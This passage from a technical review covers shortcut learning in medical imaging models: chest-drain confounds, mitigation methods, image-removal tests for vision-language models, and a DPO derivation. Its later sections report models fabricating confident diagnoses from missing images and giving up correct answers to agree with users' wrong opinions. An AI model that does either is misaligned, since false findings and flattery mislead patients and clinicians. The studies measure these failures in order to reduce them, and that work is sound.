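CheXpert has no drain labels, so Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues added some. Two data science students with no experience of medical images labelled radiographs independently and discarded those they disagreed on, until they had 300 pneumothorax images with a drain. The researchers then trained DenseNet-121 networks on CheXpert and varied the presence of drains only in the test set. With 24,000 training images, the AUC was 0.85 when every pneumothorax image had a drain and 0.77 when none did. With 4,000, it was 0.80 and 0.70, so six times as much data narrowed the gap only from about 0.10 to 0.08. None of the test images without pneumothorax showed a drain, so the test could not measure false positives caused by drains.

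This was still an audit, but the labels let others control the training data. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, the researchers used the labels to train a drain detector, ran it on all frontal CheXpert images, and kept only those with very high or very low scores. From these they built a training set of 2,307 images in which the drain matched the diagnosis in about 75% of cases. They tested on aligned comparisons, in which the images with pneumothorax show drains and the others do not, and on misaligned comparisons, in which this is reversed.

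A DenseNet-121 trained in the usual way had an AUC of 0.995 on the aligned images and 0.226 on the misaligned ones. When it compared an undrained pneumothorax with a drained chest that had no pneumothorax, it gave the drained chest the higher pneumothorax score 77% of the time. About a quarter of the training images contradicted the rule that a drain means a pneumothorax, but the network still learned it.

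The researchers' labelling method may have made the drain easier to learn. Their detector had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images. Keeping only its most confident predictions reduces labelling errors, but it probably also favours conspicuous drains. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a similar detector for the NIH images that found every drain in its test set and had an overall accuracy of 97.1%. That paper also warns that predicted labels introduce some noise.

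### Reweighting, group-robust training and last-layer retraining

In the invented hospital from the first section, the drain rule had a lower average error than the lung rule because the two groups it gets wrong are small (20 patients with a pneumothorax but no drain, and 18 with a drain but no pneumothorax).

Reweighting makes rare images count for more. If each of the four combinations of drain and diagnosis has the same total weight, the drain rule's error rises to 50% and the lung rule's to 10%, so training favours the lung rule. This weighting requires drain labels, but Just Train Twice (JTT) does not. It trains a model once, gives extra weight to the images the model got wrong, and trains again. If the first model had learned the drain rule, those images would be the 38 that contradict it. On the CheXpert split, JTT performed worse than a direct penalty on the difference between the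 average scores of drained and undrained patients with the same diagnosis.

Group-robust training, or group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), minimises the loss in whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_\theta(v, y) \mid g\big]$$

where ℓ is the loss on one image and g is the group. In the invented hospital, the worst group's error is 100% under the drain rule and 15% under the lung rule. The evidence from real hospitals is mixed. Corrections of this type made Yang's networks fairer at the training hospital, but not reliably at others. A group of 18 images is also small enough for a network to memorise.

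Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting, replaces only the final layer of a trained network and trains the new one on a small set of images in which all groups are equally common. It assumes that the network has learned to detect the disease but gives the drain too much weight in the final calculation. The table compares it with recalibration, which *Prevalence calibration* proposes. MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight are pretrained encoders that the researchers left unchanged.

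| Network | Training | Aligned AUC | Misaligned AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Ordinary | 0.995 | 0.226 |
| DenseNet-121 | Last-layer retraining | 0.806 | 0.452 |
| DenseNet-121 | Recalibration | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | Ordinary | 0.893 | 0.568 |
| MedSigLIP | Last-layer retraining | 0.731 | 0.630 |
| MedSigLIP | Recalibration | 0.757 | 0.874 |
| MedImageInsight | Ordinary | 0.898 | 0.642 |
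| MedImageInsight | Last-layer retraining | 0.747 | 0.689 |
| MedImageInsight | Recalibration | 0.730 | 0.893 |

Recalibration leaves the network unchanged and adjusts the scores of drained and undrained patients separately. Suppose 75% of drained and 25% of undrained patients in the training data have a pneumothorax. A model that fits these data includes that difference in its scores. To adjust both groups to a prevalence of 50%, recalibration divides the odds by 3 for drained patients and multiplies them by 3 for undrained patients. A drained patient's score of 0.6 falls to 0.33 and an undrained patient's score of 0.4 rises to 0.67, which reverses their order. In practice, the researchers fitted a calibration curve to each group's validation images, weighted so that both diagnoses counted equally.

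The paper concludes that the DenseNet's features still contained signs of the disease and that the final layer was the main problem. The rise from 0.226 to 0.73 supports this, but recalibration is seriously limited in practice because it requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain and normally preserves the order of patients within each group. In an emergency department where nobody has a drain, it would change how many patients exceed the threshold but leave the AUC unchanged.

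Both pretrained encoders did better on misaligned than on aligned images after recalibration. This may mean that the correction went too far and made a drain count as evidence against pneumothorax. The test split contains only 100 images, so the smaller differences in the table are uncertain.

### Penalising features that look spurious

Reweighting and group-robust training both fail when the cue and the diagnosis always coincide, as in DeGrave's COVID-19 data, because the groups they need are empty. Fel, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tested this case with CheXpert in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026). They trained on 1,152 radiographs, one per patient. Half showed both a pneumothorax and a drain, and half showed neither. The validation and test sets each contained 100 patients, 25 for each combination of pneumothorax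 and drain.

They used RAD-DINO, a pretrained chest X-ray encoder, without changing it. It turned each radiograph into an activation z, a list of 768 numbers, and a linear classifier computed the pneumothorax score s(z) = w·z + b from that list. The method adds a penalty to the classifier's usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\nu^2\big], \qquad \nu = (\nabla s \cdot u)(z \cdot u)$$

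Here u is the direction in which activations change when a drain is present. The first factor of ν measures how strongly the score responds to movement in that direction, and the second measures how far the image lies along it. For a linear classifier the gradient ∇s is w, so the penalty is zero when w is perpendicular to u. Fel and colleagues also tried several other versions of ν, including one with only the first factor.

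A simple example shows why penalising the use of a shortcut can work when the labels cannot distinguish it from the disease. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, a for air around the lung and d for a drain, each 0 or 1. In perfectly confounded data, a and d are always equal, so the scores 4a, 4d and 2a + 2d are identical on every training image and have the same loss. If training adds a penalty for using d, only 4a avoids it of these three scores.

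The researchers could find the direction u using drain labels, but they also wanted to find it without them. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, in this case 64 of 12,288. They kept the 120 features that best separated pneumothorax images from other training images. For each feature, they showed a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, a row of the five radiographs in which the feature was most active, with the active areas highlighted. The language model rated how spurious the highlighted structure looked on a scale from 0 to 10.

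The first version of the prompt was about tubes and lines and included the fact that every pneumothorax case had a drain. With this version, 24 of the 120 features scored at least 8. The second version was about anything that was not itself evidence of pneumothorax. With it, 38 features scored at least 8, including features for drains, ECG leads, text printed on the film, and image borders. Eighteen of the 38 had also been selected with the first version. The second version did not mention drains, but its examples included medical devices.

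The researchers then used the selected features to rank a separate pool of 600 radiographs. Within each diagnosis, they paired images from the top 40% with images from the bottom 40%, and the average difference between paired images gave the direction u. They could add further directions in which the pairs differed, so that the penalty covered drains on different sides or at different angles. Eight directions worked better than one, and together they almost entirely contained the direction computed from drain labels.

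Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% when the same classifier was trained on data with equal groups. The researchers also tested erasure methods, which remove the drain direction from the activations before classification. Both the penalty and erasure closed most of the gap to 56.0% when the directions came from drain labels. When the directions came from the language model's choices, some versions of the penalty matched or exceeded 56.0%.

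The encoder and test patients were the same throughout, so these results support the claim that the classifier's use of the drain caused many of its errors. They are weaker evidence that the penalty is better than balanced data. Each group has only 25 test patients, so each patient accounts for four percentage points, and a ten-point difference by chance would not be unusual. The balanced classifier is also poor, with an accuracy of 56.0% in its worst group, or about 14 of 25 patients.

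The procedure also used more drain information than the language model received. The researchers needed drain labels to select the pool of 600 images, in which all four combinations of drain and pneumothorax were equally common. They also needed them to choose the penalty's strength and the number of directions by worst-group accuracy on validation patients. A hospital that did not suspect drains could not carry out either step. If a hospital did have such a pool, it could use it for last-layer retraining instead.

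A larger test on photographs gives more confidence in the penalty. Fel and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish land birds from water birds, using photographs in which every land bird appeared on land and every water bird on water. They then tested it on 256 birds, each shown on both backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy was 51.6% with ordinary training and between 93% and 97.7% with the penalties. The radiograph results were much lower, perhaps because a thin rim of air is much harder to see than a bird.

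The bird experiments also showed that a good probe does not necessarily give a good direction for the penalty. With the encoder unchanged, a direction from a probe for the background gave a worst-group accuracy of about 80%, compared with about 90% for the average difference between paired images. A probe finds the direction that best predicts the background, but the penalty should use the direction in which the activation moves when the background changes. Fel and colleagues applied the same idea to preference training on text, which a later section covers.

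### Finding the spurious region

*RAVL* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) was an earlier attempt to find and correct unknown cues, using regions of the image. It studied vision-language models that classify an image by matching it to the most similar phrase. The method cuts images into regions and groups similar regions into clusters. It then looks for clusters that often contain the region most responsible for a wrong answer, and ranks them by how much accuracy within a class depends on whether the cluster is present. Finally, it fine-tunes the model again with a loss that pulls each class name towards the non-spurious regions and away from the spurious ones.

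The researchers planted correlations in pictures of digits, clothing and everyday scenes so that they would know the right answer in advance. This gave them 654 fine-tuned models that had demonstrably learned a known shortcut. On average, 61.8% of the ten regions that RaVL ranked highest contained the planted cue, compared with 21.2% for the best alternative, a random ranking. RaVL received accurate outlines of the objects in each image, which a hospital would not normally have.

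The correction helped less. In the 106 everyday-scene models where the search had worked best, worst-group accuracy was 31.0% after standard fine-tuning, 31.1% with a version of group DRO, 37.7% with rare images shown more often in training, and 40.8% with RaVL. The often-quoted 8.2% improvement is RaVL's relative gain over the 37.7% result, a difference of about three percentage points.

Varma and colleagues also applied the search to existing medical models. PubMedCLIP recognised an enlarged heart 15.3 percentage points more often when metal clips from the patient's clothing were visible. The search was useful here because researchers would be unlikely to list clothing clips as a cue. The result comes from an audit of one model, and patients with clips may have differed in other ways. The researchers did not test the correction on radiographs.

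### Removing the lesion and outlining it

If training data lack images that show the cue without the disease, researchers can create them. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Cognition Alignment for Gastrointestinal Diagnosis with Multimodal LLMs*, did this for endoscopy, where bubbles, mucus and the type of camera can mislead a model. Experts outlined the lesion in each image, and the researchers blurred it out and labelled the new image "normal". Each background then appears once with disease and once without, so within these pairs the background alone cannot predict the label. Applied to radiographs, the same step would supply the missing images of patients with a chest drain but no pneumothorax.

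The researchers first trained a general vision-language model with SFT on 19,736 images with step-by-step descriptions. They then added the blurred images in a second stage that used GRPO with automatic rewards for the correct diagnosis, required headings and expected keywords, so this stage was neither supervised training nor preference learning. Average accuracy across five collections rose from 66.31% to 67.67% for the largest model and from 54.49% to 57.40% for the smallest. Models trained in both stages also lost less accuracy when the researchers added spots that imitated bubbles and reflections.

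How much the blurred images contributed is unclear, because the second stage also added new rewards and 200 more training steps. The ablation experiments removed individual rewards but not the blurred images. Zheng and colleagues found that blurring the lesion gave higher accuracy than covering it with a white patch. However, a model could learn that a blurred patch means "normal", just as the classifier trained on RoentMod's images learned that one finding excludes the others. Blurring healthy tissue in images that still contain a lesion would test whether this happens.

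The paper gives a proof that a strong enough penalty on disease predictions for lesion-free images removes the influence of the background, but the proof has a gap. The model's output is a logistic function, which approaches zero as its input tends to minus infinity, whereas the conclusion of the proof is that the background's contribution to that input tends to zero. The simpler argument about paired backgrounds does not depend on this step.

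Training with lesion outlines can also focus a model on the relevant part of an image. In *Beyond Classification*, Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, to predict both the diagnosis and the lesion's outline. They measured how often the patch most similar to the network's overall summary of the image lay inside a box around the lesion.

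| Images | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and outline |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 7.1% | 12.8% |
| Skin lesions | 39.3% | 26.8% |
| Pneumothorax | 4.0% | 12.1% |

The outlines helped for pneumothorax, where the diseased area covers an average of only 0.82% of the image. For skin lesions, they made localisation worse, even though diagnostic accuracy rose from 83.0% to 86.2%. A network can evidently learn to outline a lesion without using that outline for its diagnosis. Bai and colleagues got the highest average, 41.0%, by fine-tuning a model pretrained on medical images and text, but that model reached only 7.6% for pneumothorax.

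The measure describes similarity inside the network, so it does not show which parts of the image the model relies on for its answer. The highest-scoring patch may have little influence on that answer, and a box around a pneumothorax may also contain the chest drain. Training on both the original radiographs and copies with the drain edited out would address the drain shortcut more directly.

### Unknown cues and several cues at once

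Several of these methods can suggest a cue that nobody has labelled, but each has limitations. JTT learns from the first model's errors, and the drain rule makes none in perfectly confounded data. In ordinary data, some of the errors are wrong labels, which JTT then emphasises. RaVL looks for cues that fit inside a region, so it is unsuited to finding cues like contrast or sharpness. The language model in the CheXpert experiment judged only the 120 features most strongly linked to the diagnosis, using five images for each.

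The layer researchers inspect may also matter. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers trained convolutional networks on artificially biased images and attached probes at different depths. Noise spread over the whole image emerged as a shortcut in early layers, while a red square emerged in later ones.

Labels do not solve the problem when there are many cues. One cue and one diagnosis give four groups, and each further yes-or-no cue doubles the number. Five cues would give 64 groups, so the 100 test patients in the CheXpert experiment would leave an average of fewer than two per group. Group DRO would then adjust the training based on errors on one or two images.

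Training a model to ignore one cue may shift it to another. Suppose that in the invented hospital the 98 patients with drains are also the only ones with ECG leads. A model trained to ignore the drain can switch to the leads without losing accuracy. Its measured reliance on the drain falls from 100% to zero, but its answers on ordinary images are unchanged, and it still misses all 20 untreated pneumothoraces. The Dartmouth network that predicted diet from knee radiographs shifted between cues in this way.

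A model can also relearn a cue in a different form. The encoder could not change in the CheXpert experiment, but when Fel and colleagues let it train on the bird photographs while penalising one fixed direction, it began to represent the background along another. Recalculating the direction every 50 training steps largely prevented this, and worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to 95%. To show that a correction worked, researchers therefore need to measure reliance on uncorrected cues as well as accuracy on untreated patients.

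## Tests that remove, swap or contradict the image

The cues tested in the preceding sections were all in the image, but the question given to a VLM, or the list of possible answers, can also reveal the answer. "Which lobe contains the mass?" implies that there is a mass. If three of the four options don't fit the symptoms in the question, a model can pick the fourth without using the image.

Radiology reports contain another cue, because radiologists tend to write the same sentences in the same order. After a sentence about an enlarged heart and small effusions, a model can predict one about oedema from the words alone. *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (2026) describes controlled experiments by Cheng and Subramanian in which models did better with a real image than with a blank one. The gap narrowed as the researchers supplied more of the preceding report, so the later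 parts of a report depended less on the image. The training data can encourage this reliance on text. *Beyond Report Imitation* (2026) points out that an ultrasound report may describe parts of the scan that nobody archived. SFT raises the probability of those statements too, although the training images contain no evidence for them.

### What to show instead of the image

To measure how much an answer depends on the image, researchers keep the question and change what comes with it.

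| The model receives | What remains | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No image | The text | The model may refuse to answer, which is the right response |
| A blank image | The text and an empty picture | Training images do not look like this |
| The same image in scrambled patches | Brightness, texture, scanner traces and some small lesions | The patches may still reveal the hospital or the disease |
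| Another patient's image | A realistic picture with the wrong content | The correct answer may happen to be the same |
| A similar image with a different answer | Everything except the finding in question | Researchers need reliable labels or a precise edit |

A model that keeps its accuracy without an image must be using the text. Scrambling the image is a weaker test, because a single patch can carry a lot of information. Networks in the study by Gichoya and colleagues could recognise race from one ninth of a radiograph. Swapping in a similar image with a different answer is the strictest test, since a model has to use the finding itself to get both images right.

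### Visual reliance and image sensitivity

Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measure the effect of swapping in another patient's image in two ways. Visual reliance is the accuracy with the real image minus the accuracy with the wrong one, both scored against the correct answer for the real image. Image sensitivity is the share of answers that change, whether or not they were correct. This is the reliance measure from the first section, with the whole image as the cue. A high value is desirable here, but would be a fault if the cue were a chest drain.

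The two measures can disagree. Suppose two models answer the same ten yes-or-no questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with both images | 4 | 4 |
| Correct only with the real image | 3 | 3 |
| Correct only with the wrong image | 3 | 0 |
| Correct with neither | 0 | 3 |
| Accuracy with the real image | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy with the wrong image | 70% | 40% |
| Visual reliance | 0 points | 30 points |
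| Image sensitivity | 60% | 30% |

On yes-or-no questions, image sensitivity is the share of questions on which the real image helps plus the share on which it harms, and visual reliance is the first share minus the second. Model A changes six answers when the image is swapped for another patient's, but it is no more accurate with the right image than with the wrong one. Model B changes only three answers, and the real image had helped in all three cases.

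Zafar and colleagues found a case like model A when they tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general VLM without medical fine-tuning. They used 100 questions from each of four collections and set the model to always give the same answer to the same input, so none of the changes came from random sampling.

| Collection | Real image | Blank image | Wrong image | Visual reliance | Image sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
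| PathVQA (microscopy) | 62% | 48% | 62% | 0 points | 42% |
| PMC-VQA (mixed) | 50% | 29% | 25% | 25 points | 63% |
| SLAKE (radiology) | 60% | 53% | 43% | 17 points | 45% |
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 54% | 44% | 45% | 9 points | 43% |

On PathVQA, the model changed 42% of its answers when it received a different slide, but its accuracy stayed at 62%. The test had only 100 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for visual reliance runs from −12 to +13 points, so the right slide may still help a little.

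Zafar and colleagues interpret an image sensitivity below 50% as a sign that answers do not depend on the image. That threshold is too strict for yes-or-no questions. If "yes" is correct for half the images, a model that always answers correctly will give the same answer half the time when the image is replaced with a random one, so its image sensitivity will be 50%. The metrics are more useful for comparing models on the same questions and swaps, as Zafar and colleagues did with models before and after RLVR (covered in a later section).

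Choosing the replacement by its label removes this problem. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about MIMIC-CXR radiographs. They swapped in another patient's radiograph with either the same label or the opposite one. A model that uses the relevant finding should keep its answer after a same-label swap and reverse it after an opposite-label swap.

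One model answered "yes" whatever the image showed. Another changed its answers when the image changed, but the changes did not follow the label, so measuring image sensitivity alone would have made it look better grounded than it was. Four systems used the image, but when it was swapped for one with the opposite label, they kept about half of their originally correct answers, which were now wrong. The systems fell into the same categories in a repeat of the audit on CheXpert.

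Lotfinia and colleagues also covered the region that a radiologist had marked and, as a control, an equal area elsewhere in the image. The control separates the effect of hiding the finding from the effect of any black patch. The models were no more confident in correct answers that depended on the marked region than in correct answers that did not, so a doctor could not use the confidence score to tell them apart.

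### Accuracy without any image

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six standard benchmarks, three medical and three general. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro. They used the same prompts with and without images, so the models were not told that an image was missing. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy with images. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, and was highest on the medical ones.

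These percentages, which the researchers call mirage scores, include lucky guesses. The 430 questions they used from VQA-RAD all have yes-or-no answers, so a model that is 80% accurate with the images would have a mirage score of 62.5% if it guessed at random without them. Guessing helps less on the other two medical benchmarks, which have five options per question. The table gives the accuracy of three of the models on those two benchmarks. The no-image figures are calculated from the published counts of correct answers.

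| Model | MicroVQA, no image | MicroVQA, with image | MedXpertQA-MM, no image | MedXpertQA-MM, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 43.9% | 65.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 49.2% | 65.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 37.9% | 77.8% |

All three did better than the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-5.1 kept 71% of its accuracy on MicroVQA, or 57% after subtracting 20 points from both figures. Asadi and colleagues write that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. The counts for Gemini-3-Pro do not fit this, because images added 36.7 points on MicroVQA and 39.9 on MedXpertQA-MM, more than the model achieved without them. These counts come from a separate part of the study, and the main result may rest on different runs.

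Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only language model with about three billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest radiographs. The training data included the questions and answers but not the images. On held-out test questions, the model beat all the large multimodal models in the comparison and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test questions in its original training.

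The radiologists had not practised on 100,000 questions in the same format, so the result does not mean the model is better at diagnosis. The model probably learned regularities in how the questions and options were written. Asadi and colleagues tested Gemini-3-Pro without images and found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised its accuracy, which is another sign of such regularities.

Asadi and colleagues then told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to guess. Its accuracy fell on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and the general academic benchmark MMMU-Pro, although the image had been missing in the earlier condition too. They suggest that a model behaves more cautiously when told to guess, and otherwise uses patterns in the questions that nobody has identified. But the new instruction also asked the model to give a reason for its choice, which could have affected the result,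 and they tested only one model. Whatever the cause, benchmark developers often ask a model to guess without images so that they can discard questions that don't need one, and this check may miss many of those questions.

### What the missing image reveals

High accuracy without images shows that a benchmark's text contains much of the answer, but not that a model uses the text when it also has an image. Suppose 100 questions ask which side a pneumothorax is on, and the answer is "right" for 70 of them. Model C reads the side correctly from every image, but answers "right" if there is no image. Its accuracy is 100% with images and 70% without, which gives a mirage score of 70%. Model D always answers "right", so its accuracy is 70% with or without images and its mirage score is 100%. A model can therefore have a mirage score of 70%, like the average in the study, even if it relies on the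 image whenever it has one. An opposite-label swap would distinguish the two models, because C would reverse all its answers and D would reverse none.

The text-only model shows that a high score on ReXVQA does not require any visual evidence of disease, just as the rule that used only the hospital showed this for the data in Zech's study. It does not show which cues a different model used to get its score, and Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images.

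One proposed way to clean a benchmark is to remove every question that at least one of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed 77% of MicroVQA, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4% on the 240 questions that remained. Some of the removed questions probably did require the image, because if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions. The procedure also keeps the questions on which the text misled all three models. Any of these models that gave the same answer with and without the image would get those questions wrong. This may be why GPT-5.1 did worse than chance, although the remaining questions could also be harder.

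In another part of the study, the researchers wrote 200 questions about images, such as a request to interpret a chest X-ray, and sent them to the models without any image. GPT-5 judged the answers, counting one as confident if it neither expressed uncertainty nor mentioned that the image was missing. The models confidently described an image more than 60% of the time, averaged over 20 subject categories. When also instructed to rely on the visual evidence, most models confidently described an image 90–100% of the time.

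In a further test, the researchers asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis from a non-existent chest X-ray, brain MRI, heart tracing, pathology slide and photograph of a mole, 200 times each. It often gave a normal result or no diagnosis, but overall it more often reported a disease, including heart attacks and melanomas that would need urgent treatment. The prompt stated that one image was attached, as the software around a model may do, so the test imitates a failed upload. A fabricated diagnosis in that situation is dangerous even if the model reads real images well. Model C could fail in this way too.

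### Single statements in radiology reports

A model's report may contain a dozen statements, only some of which depend on the image. Researchers usually compare these reports with a radiologist's version by counting shared words or checking which findings both mention. Word overlap is a poor measure of whether a report is grounded in the image, because reports on most radiographs use similar sentences. *Measuring What VLMs Don't Say* (Parikh, Feragen and colleagues, 2026) describes "template collapse", in which a model produces generic text that scores well on overlap but leaves out clinical terms.

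Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues (2026), in *SHOVIR*, test individual findings instead. Their benchmark uses chest radiographs from MIMIC-CXR and PadChest-GR on which boxes mark the location of each disease. The researchers generate a report from the original image, cover one or more of the boxes, generate a second report and compare the findings. They look for two types of error:

- In a direct shortcut, the model still reports a disease after the researchers have covered the evidence for it.
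- In a contextual shortcut, the model stops detecting a disease after the researchers have covered other diseases in the image, although its own region is still visible.

For example, a radiograph might show a left effusion and an enlarged heart. If the report still mentions the effusion when a box covers it, the model may have inferred it from the heart. If covering only the heart removes the effusion from the report, the model relied on the heart to detect it. RoentMod's experiments showed the same dependence between diseases by adding findings to normal images, but Ruffini and colleagues remove findings from images of sick patients, where several diseases often occur together.

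The amount of shortcut behaviour varied substantially among the eight VLMs tested and between the two datasets. The models that wrote the best reports on the original images were not necessarily the best grounded. A fluent and accurate report may therefore include statements that are not based on visible evidence, and the usual quality scores cannot identify which models have this problem.

Both types of error need careful interpretation. A large effusion can push the heart to one side, so a model might correctly infer the effusion from something outside the box. The contextual test can also penalise sound reasoning, since an enlarged heart makes fluid in the lungs more likely, and a radiologist would take that into account when an image is doubtful. Covering a region may itself disturb the model, as with the masked lungs in Sourget's study.

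Some newer models give a location for each finding, but *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that a model can assign a plausible region to a statement that did not depend on that region.

### Questions that contradict the image

A question can also contain a false premise. If a user asks how large the pneumothorax is and the radiograph shows none, the model should say that there is none. In *MedVIGIL*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put such questions to 16 models. Four radiologists helped build and check the 300-case benchmark. Each question has five options, and the last is a refusal written for that case, for instance that there is no pneumothorax to measure. The silent failure rate is the share of false-premise questions for which the model chooses an option other than the refusal.

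A radiologist who had not helped to write the questions had a silent failure rate of 5.8%. Jiang and colleagues combine safety on these questions, ordinary accuracy and use of the relevant image region into a score out of 100, giving more weight to failures that could cause greater harm. They use a harmonic mean, so a model cannot do well by refusing every question. The radiologist scored 83.3 and the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 69.2. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the model whose accuracy depended most on whether the relevant region was visible.

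### The user's opinion as a cue

When a user states an opinion, a model can also adopt it without checking it against the image. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to agree with the user over the evidence. The opinion is a text cue that the model uses as a shortcut.

*EchoBench* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measures sycophancy with 2,122 multiple-choice questions about diagnosis, each with its own image. The images cover 18 hospital departments and 20 imaging types. The researchers wrote 90 prompts that suggest a wrong answer, ten for each of nine situations, such as a patient who has read something online, an overconfident physician or a student who defers to a professor. They tested 24 models. The sycophancy rate is the share of all questions on which the model chooses the user's wrong option.

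| Model | Accuracy with no opinion | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 48.1% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.7% | 46.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 43.5% | 55.4% |
| GPT-4o | 63.1% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.4% | 58.4% |
| MedDr (medical) | 52.5% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.3% | 59.2% |
| LLaVA-Med 1.5 (medical) | 32.8% | 98.8% |

The rates overstate the effect of the opinion because they include errors the model would have made anyway. DeepSeek-VL-7B gets 51.9% of the questions wrong when nobody suggests an answer. If each question had three wrong options and these errors were spread evenly, 17.3% of its answers would match the user's option by chance. The opinion would then account for about 21 of the 38.5 percentage points. The researchers also kept only prompts that had induced agreement in preliminary trials, so ordinary users would probably have less influence.

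Two of the four medical models had sycophancy rates above 95%, but this may reflect a lack of skill more than a tendency to agree. Yuan and colleagues attribute the poor results of models like LLaVA-Med mainly to a failure to follow instructions. A model that can't interpret the image or the task may repeat the only option the user mentions. Across departments, sycophancy was lower where the models were more accurate, which fits this explanation.

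In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested five models that write out their reasoning, using only questions that a model answered correctly before the user stated an opinion. The questions came from four collections, of which only PathVQA is medical. When the user simply asserted a wrong answer, the share of final answers that changed to match it ranged from 30.8% for Gemini-3-Flash-Preview to 78.9% for GPT-5.4-Mini. These rates cover all four collections. Some changes could still be random, even though the model's first answer was correct. This is a particular concern on PathVQA, where the user always asserts the opposite of the correct answer, so any change to that opposite counts as agreement.

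The two studies differ on which opinions have the most influence. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models are especially vulnerable to apparent authority. But the rate for GPT-4o was lowest with the overconfident physician (46.4%) and highest with a patient who trusted a hospital in a more developed region (69.0%). Islam and colleagues found that a plain assertion changed more answers on average than a claim of authority (57.9% against 45.1%). The effect of authority evidently depends on the model and the wording.

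A model should not ignore every opinion either, since the user may be right. In another test, Yuan and colleagues told models the correct answer after they had answered wrongly. Gemini 2.0 Flash corrected 96.0% of its errors and GPT-4.1 only 17.4%, although the two have nearly the same accuracy and sycophancy rate. A low sycophancy rate alone therefore doesn't show that a model responds sensibly to opinions, because a model that resists wrong suggestions may also reject correct ones.

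*Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) proposes VIPER, a prompting method that aims to make models resist such pressure. In a single call, the model filters the user's message, then bases its answer on the image. The study compares VIPER with three others by resistance rate.

| Model | Role playing | Step-by-step reasoning | Visual cues | VIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
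| GPT-4o | 57.1% | 27.4% | 33.5% | 69.4% |
| Doubao-Vision | 22.7% | 24.4% | 13.0% | 31.1% |
| Claude-3-Opus | 25.0% | 6.4% | 7.4% | 28.8% |
| Llama3.2-Vision-11B | 18.5% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 20.8% |

VIPER produced the highest resistance rate for each of these models, but only GPT-4o resisted more than a third of the time. Asking for step-by-step reasoning was much less effective than VIPER for GPT-4o and Claude-3-Opus, so a longer explanation does not necessarily make the answer fit the image better.

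Yuan and colleagues tested each model in EchoBench as its developers had released it, so the benchmark does not compare the same model before and after preference training. The closest comparison is between LLaVA-1.5-7B, with a sycophancy rate of 55.4%, and LLaVA-Med 1.5, at 98.8%. The two models come from the same family, but they differ by fine-tuning on medical data, not on preferences. Islam and colleagues report that the VIPER study also found more changed answers after medical fine-tuning, and its comparison of prompting methods did not alter the models' training. Preference data can reward agreement with the user, for reasons the next section explains, but we cannot tell from these rates how much of a model's sycophancy came from preference training.

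## Theory and controlled experiments on preference learning

Preference training can change how much a model relies on a cue whenever preferred and rejected answers differ in that cue. For example, people may favour longer or more agreeable answers even when shorter or blunter ones are just as accurate. Moya and colleagues used a simplified model to work out what DPO learns from such data, and several other groups have measured the effect in real language models. Nearly all of this research uses only text.

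### The change that DPO makes

Suppose a list of numerical features, φ(x, y), describes each answer y to a prompt x. Some features, which Moya and colleagues call causal, reflect the answer's quality, such as its accuracy. Others, such as length, are spurious. The model is log-linear, meaning it gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(θ·φ), where θ contains one weight per feature. The reference model has weights θ_ref, and training changes them by θ̃ = θ − θ_ref.

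Let Δφ be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one. The DPO loss for a pair is −log σ(βθ̃·Δφ), and the best θ̃ can be derived in four steps.

1. The gradient of the loss for one pair is −βwΔφ, where w = 1 − σ(βθ̃·Δφ).

2. If the margin βθ̃·Δφ is small, σ(z) is close to ½ + z/4, so w is close to ½ − (β/4)θ̃·Δφ.

3. Averaging over all pairs gives the gradient −(β/2)μ + (β²/4)Σθ̃. Here μ is the mean of Δφ, and Σ is its second moment, the mean of ΔφΔφᵀ.

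4. Training stops changing the weights when this gradient is zero, so

$$\tilde{\theta} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

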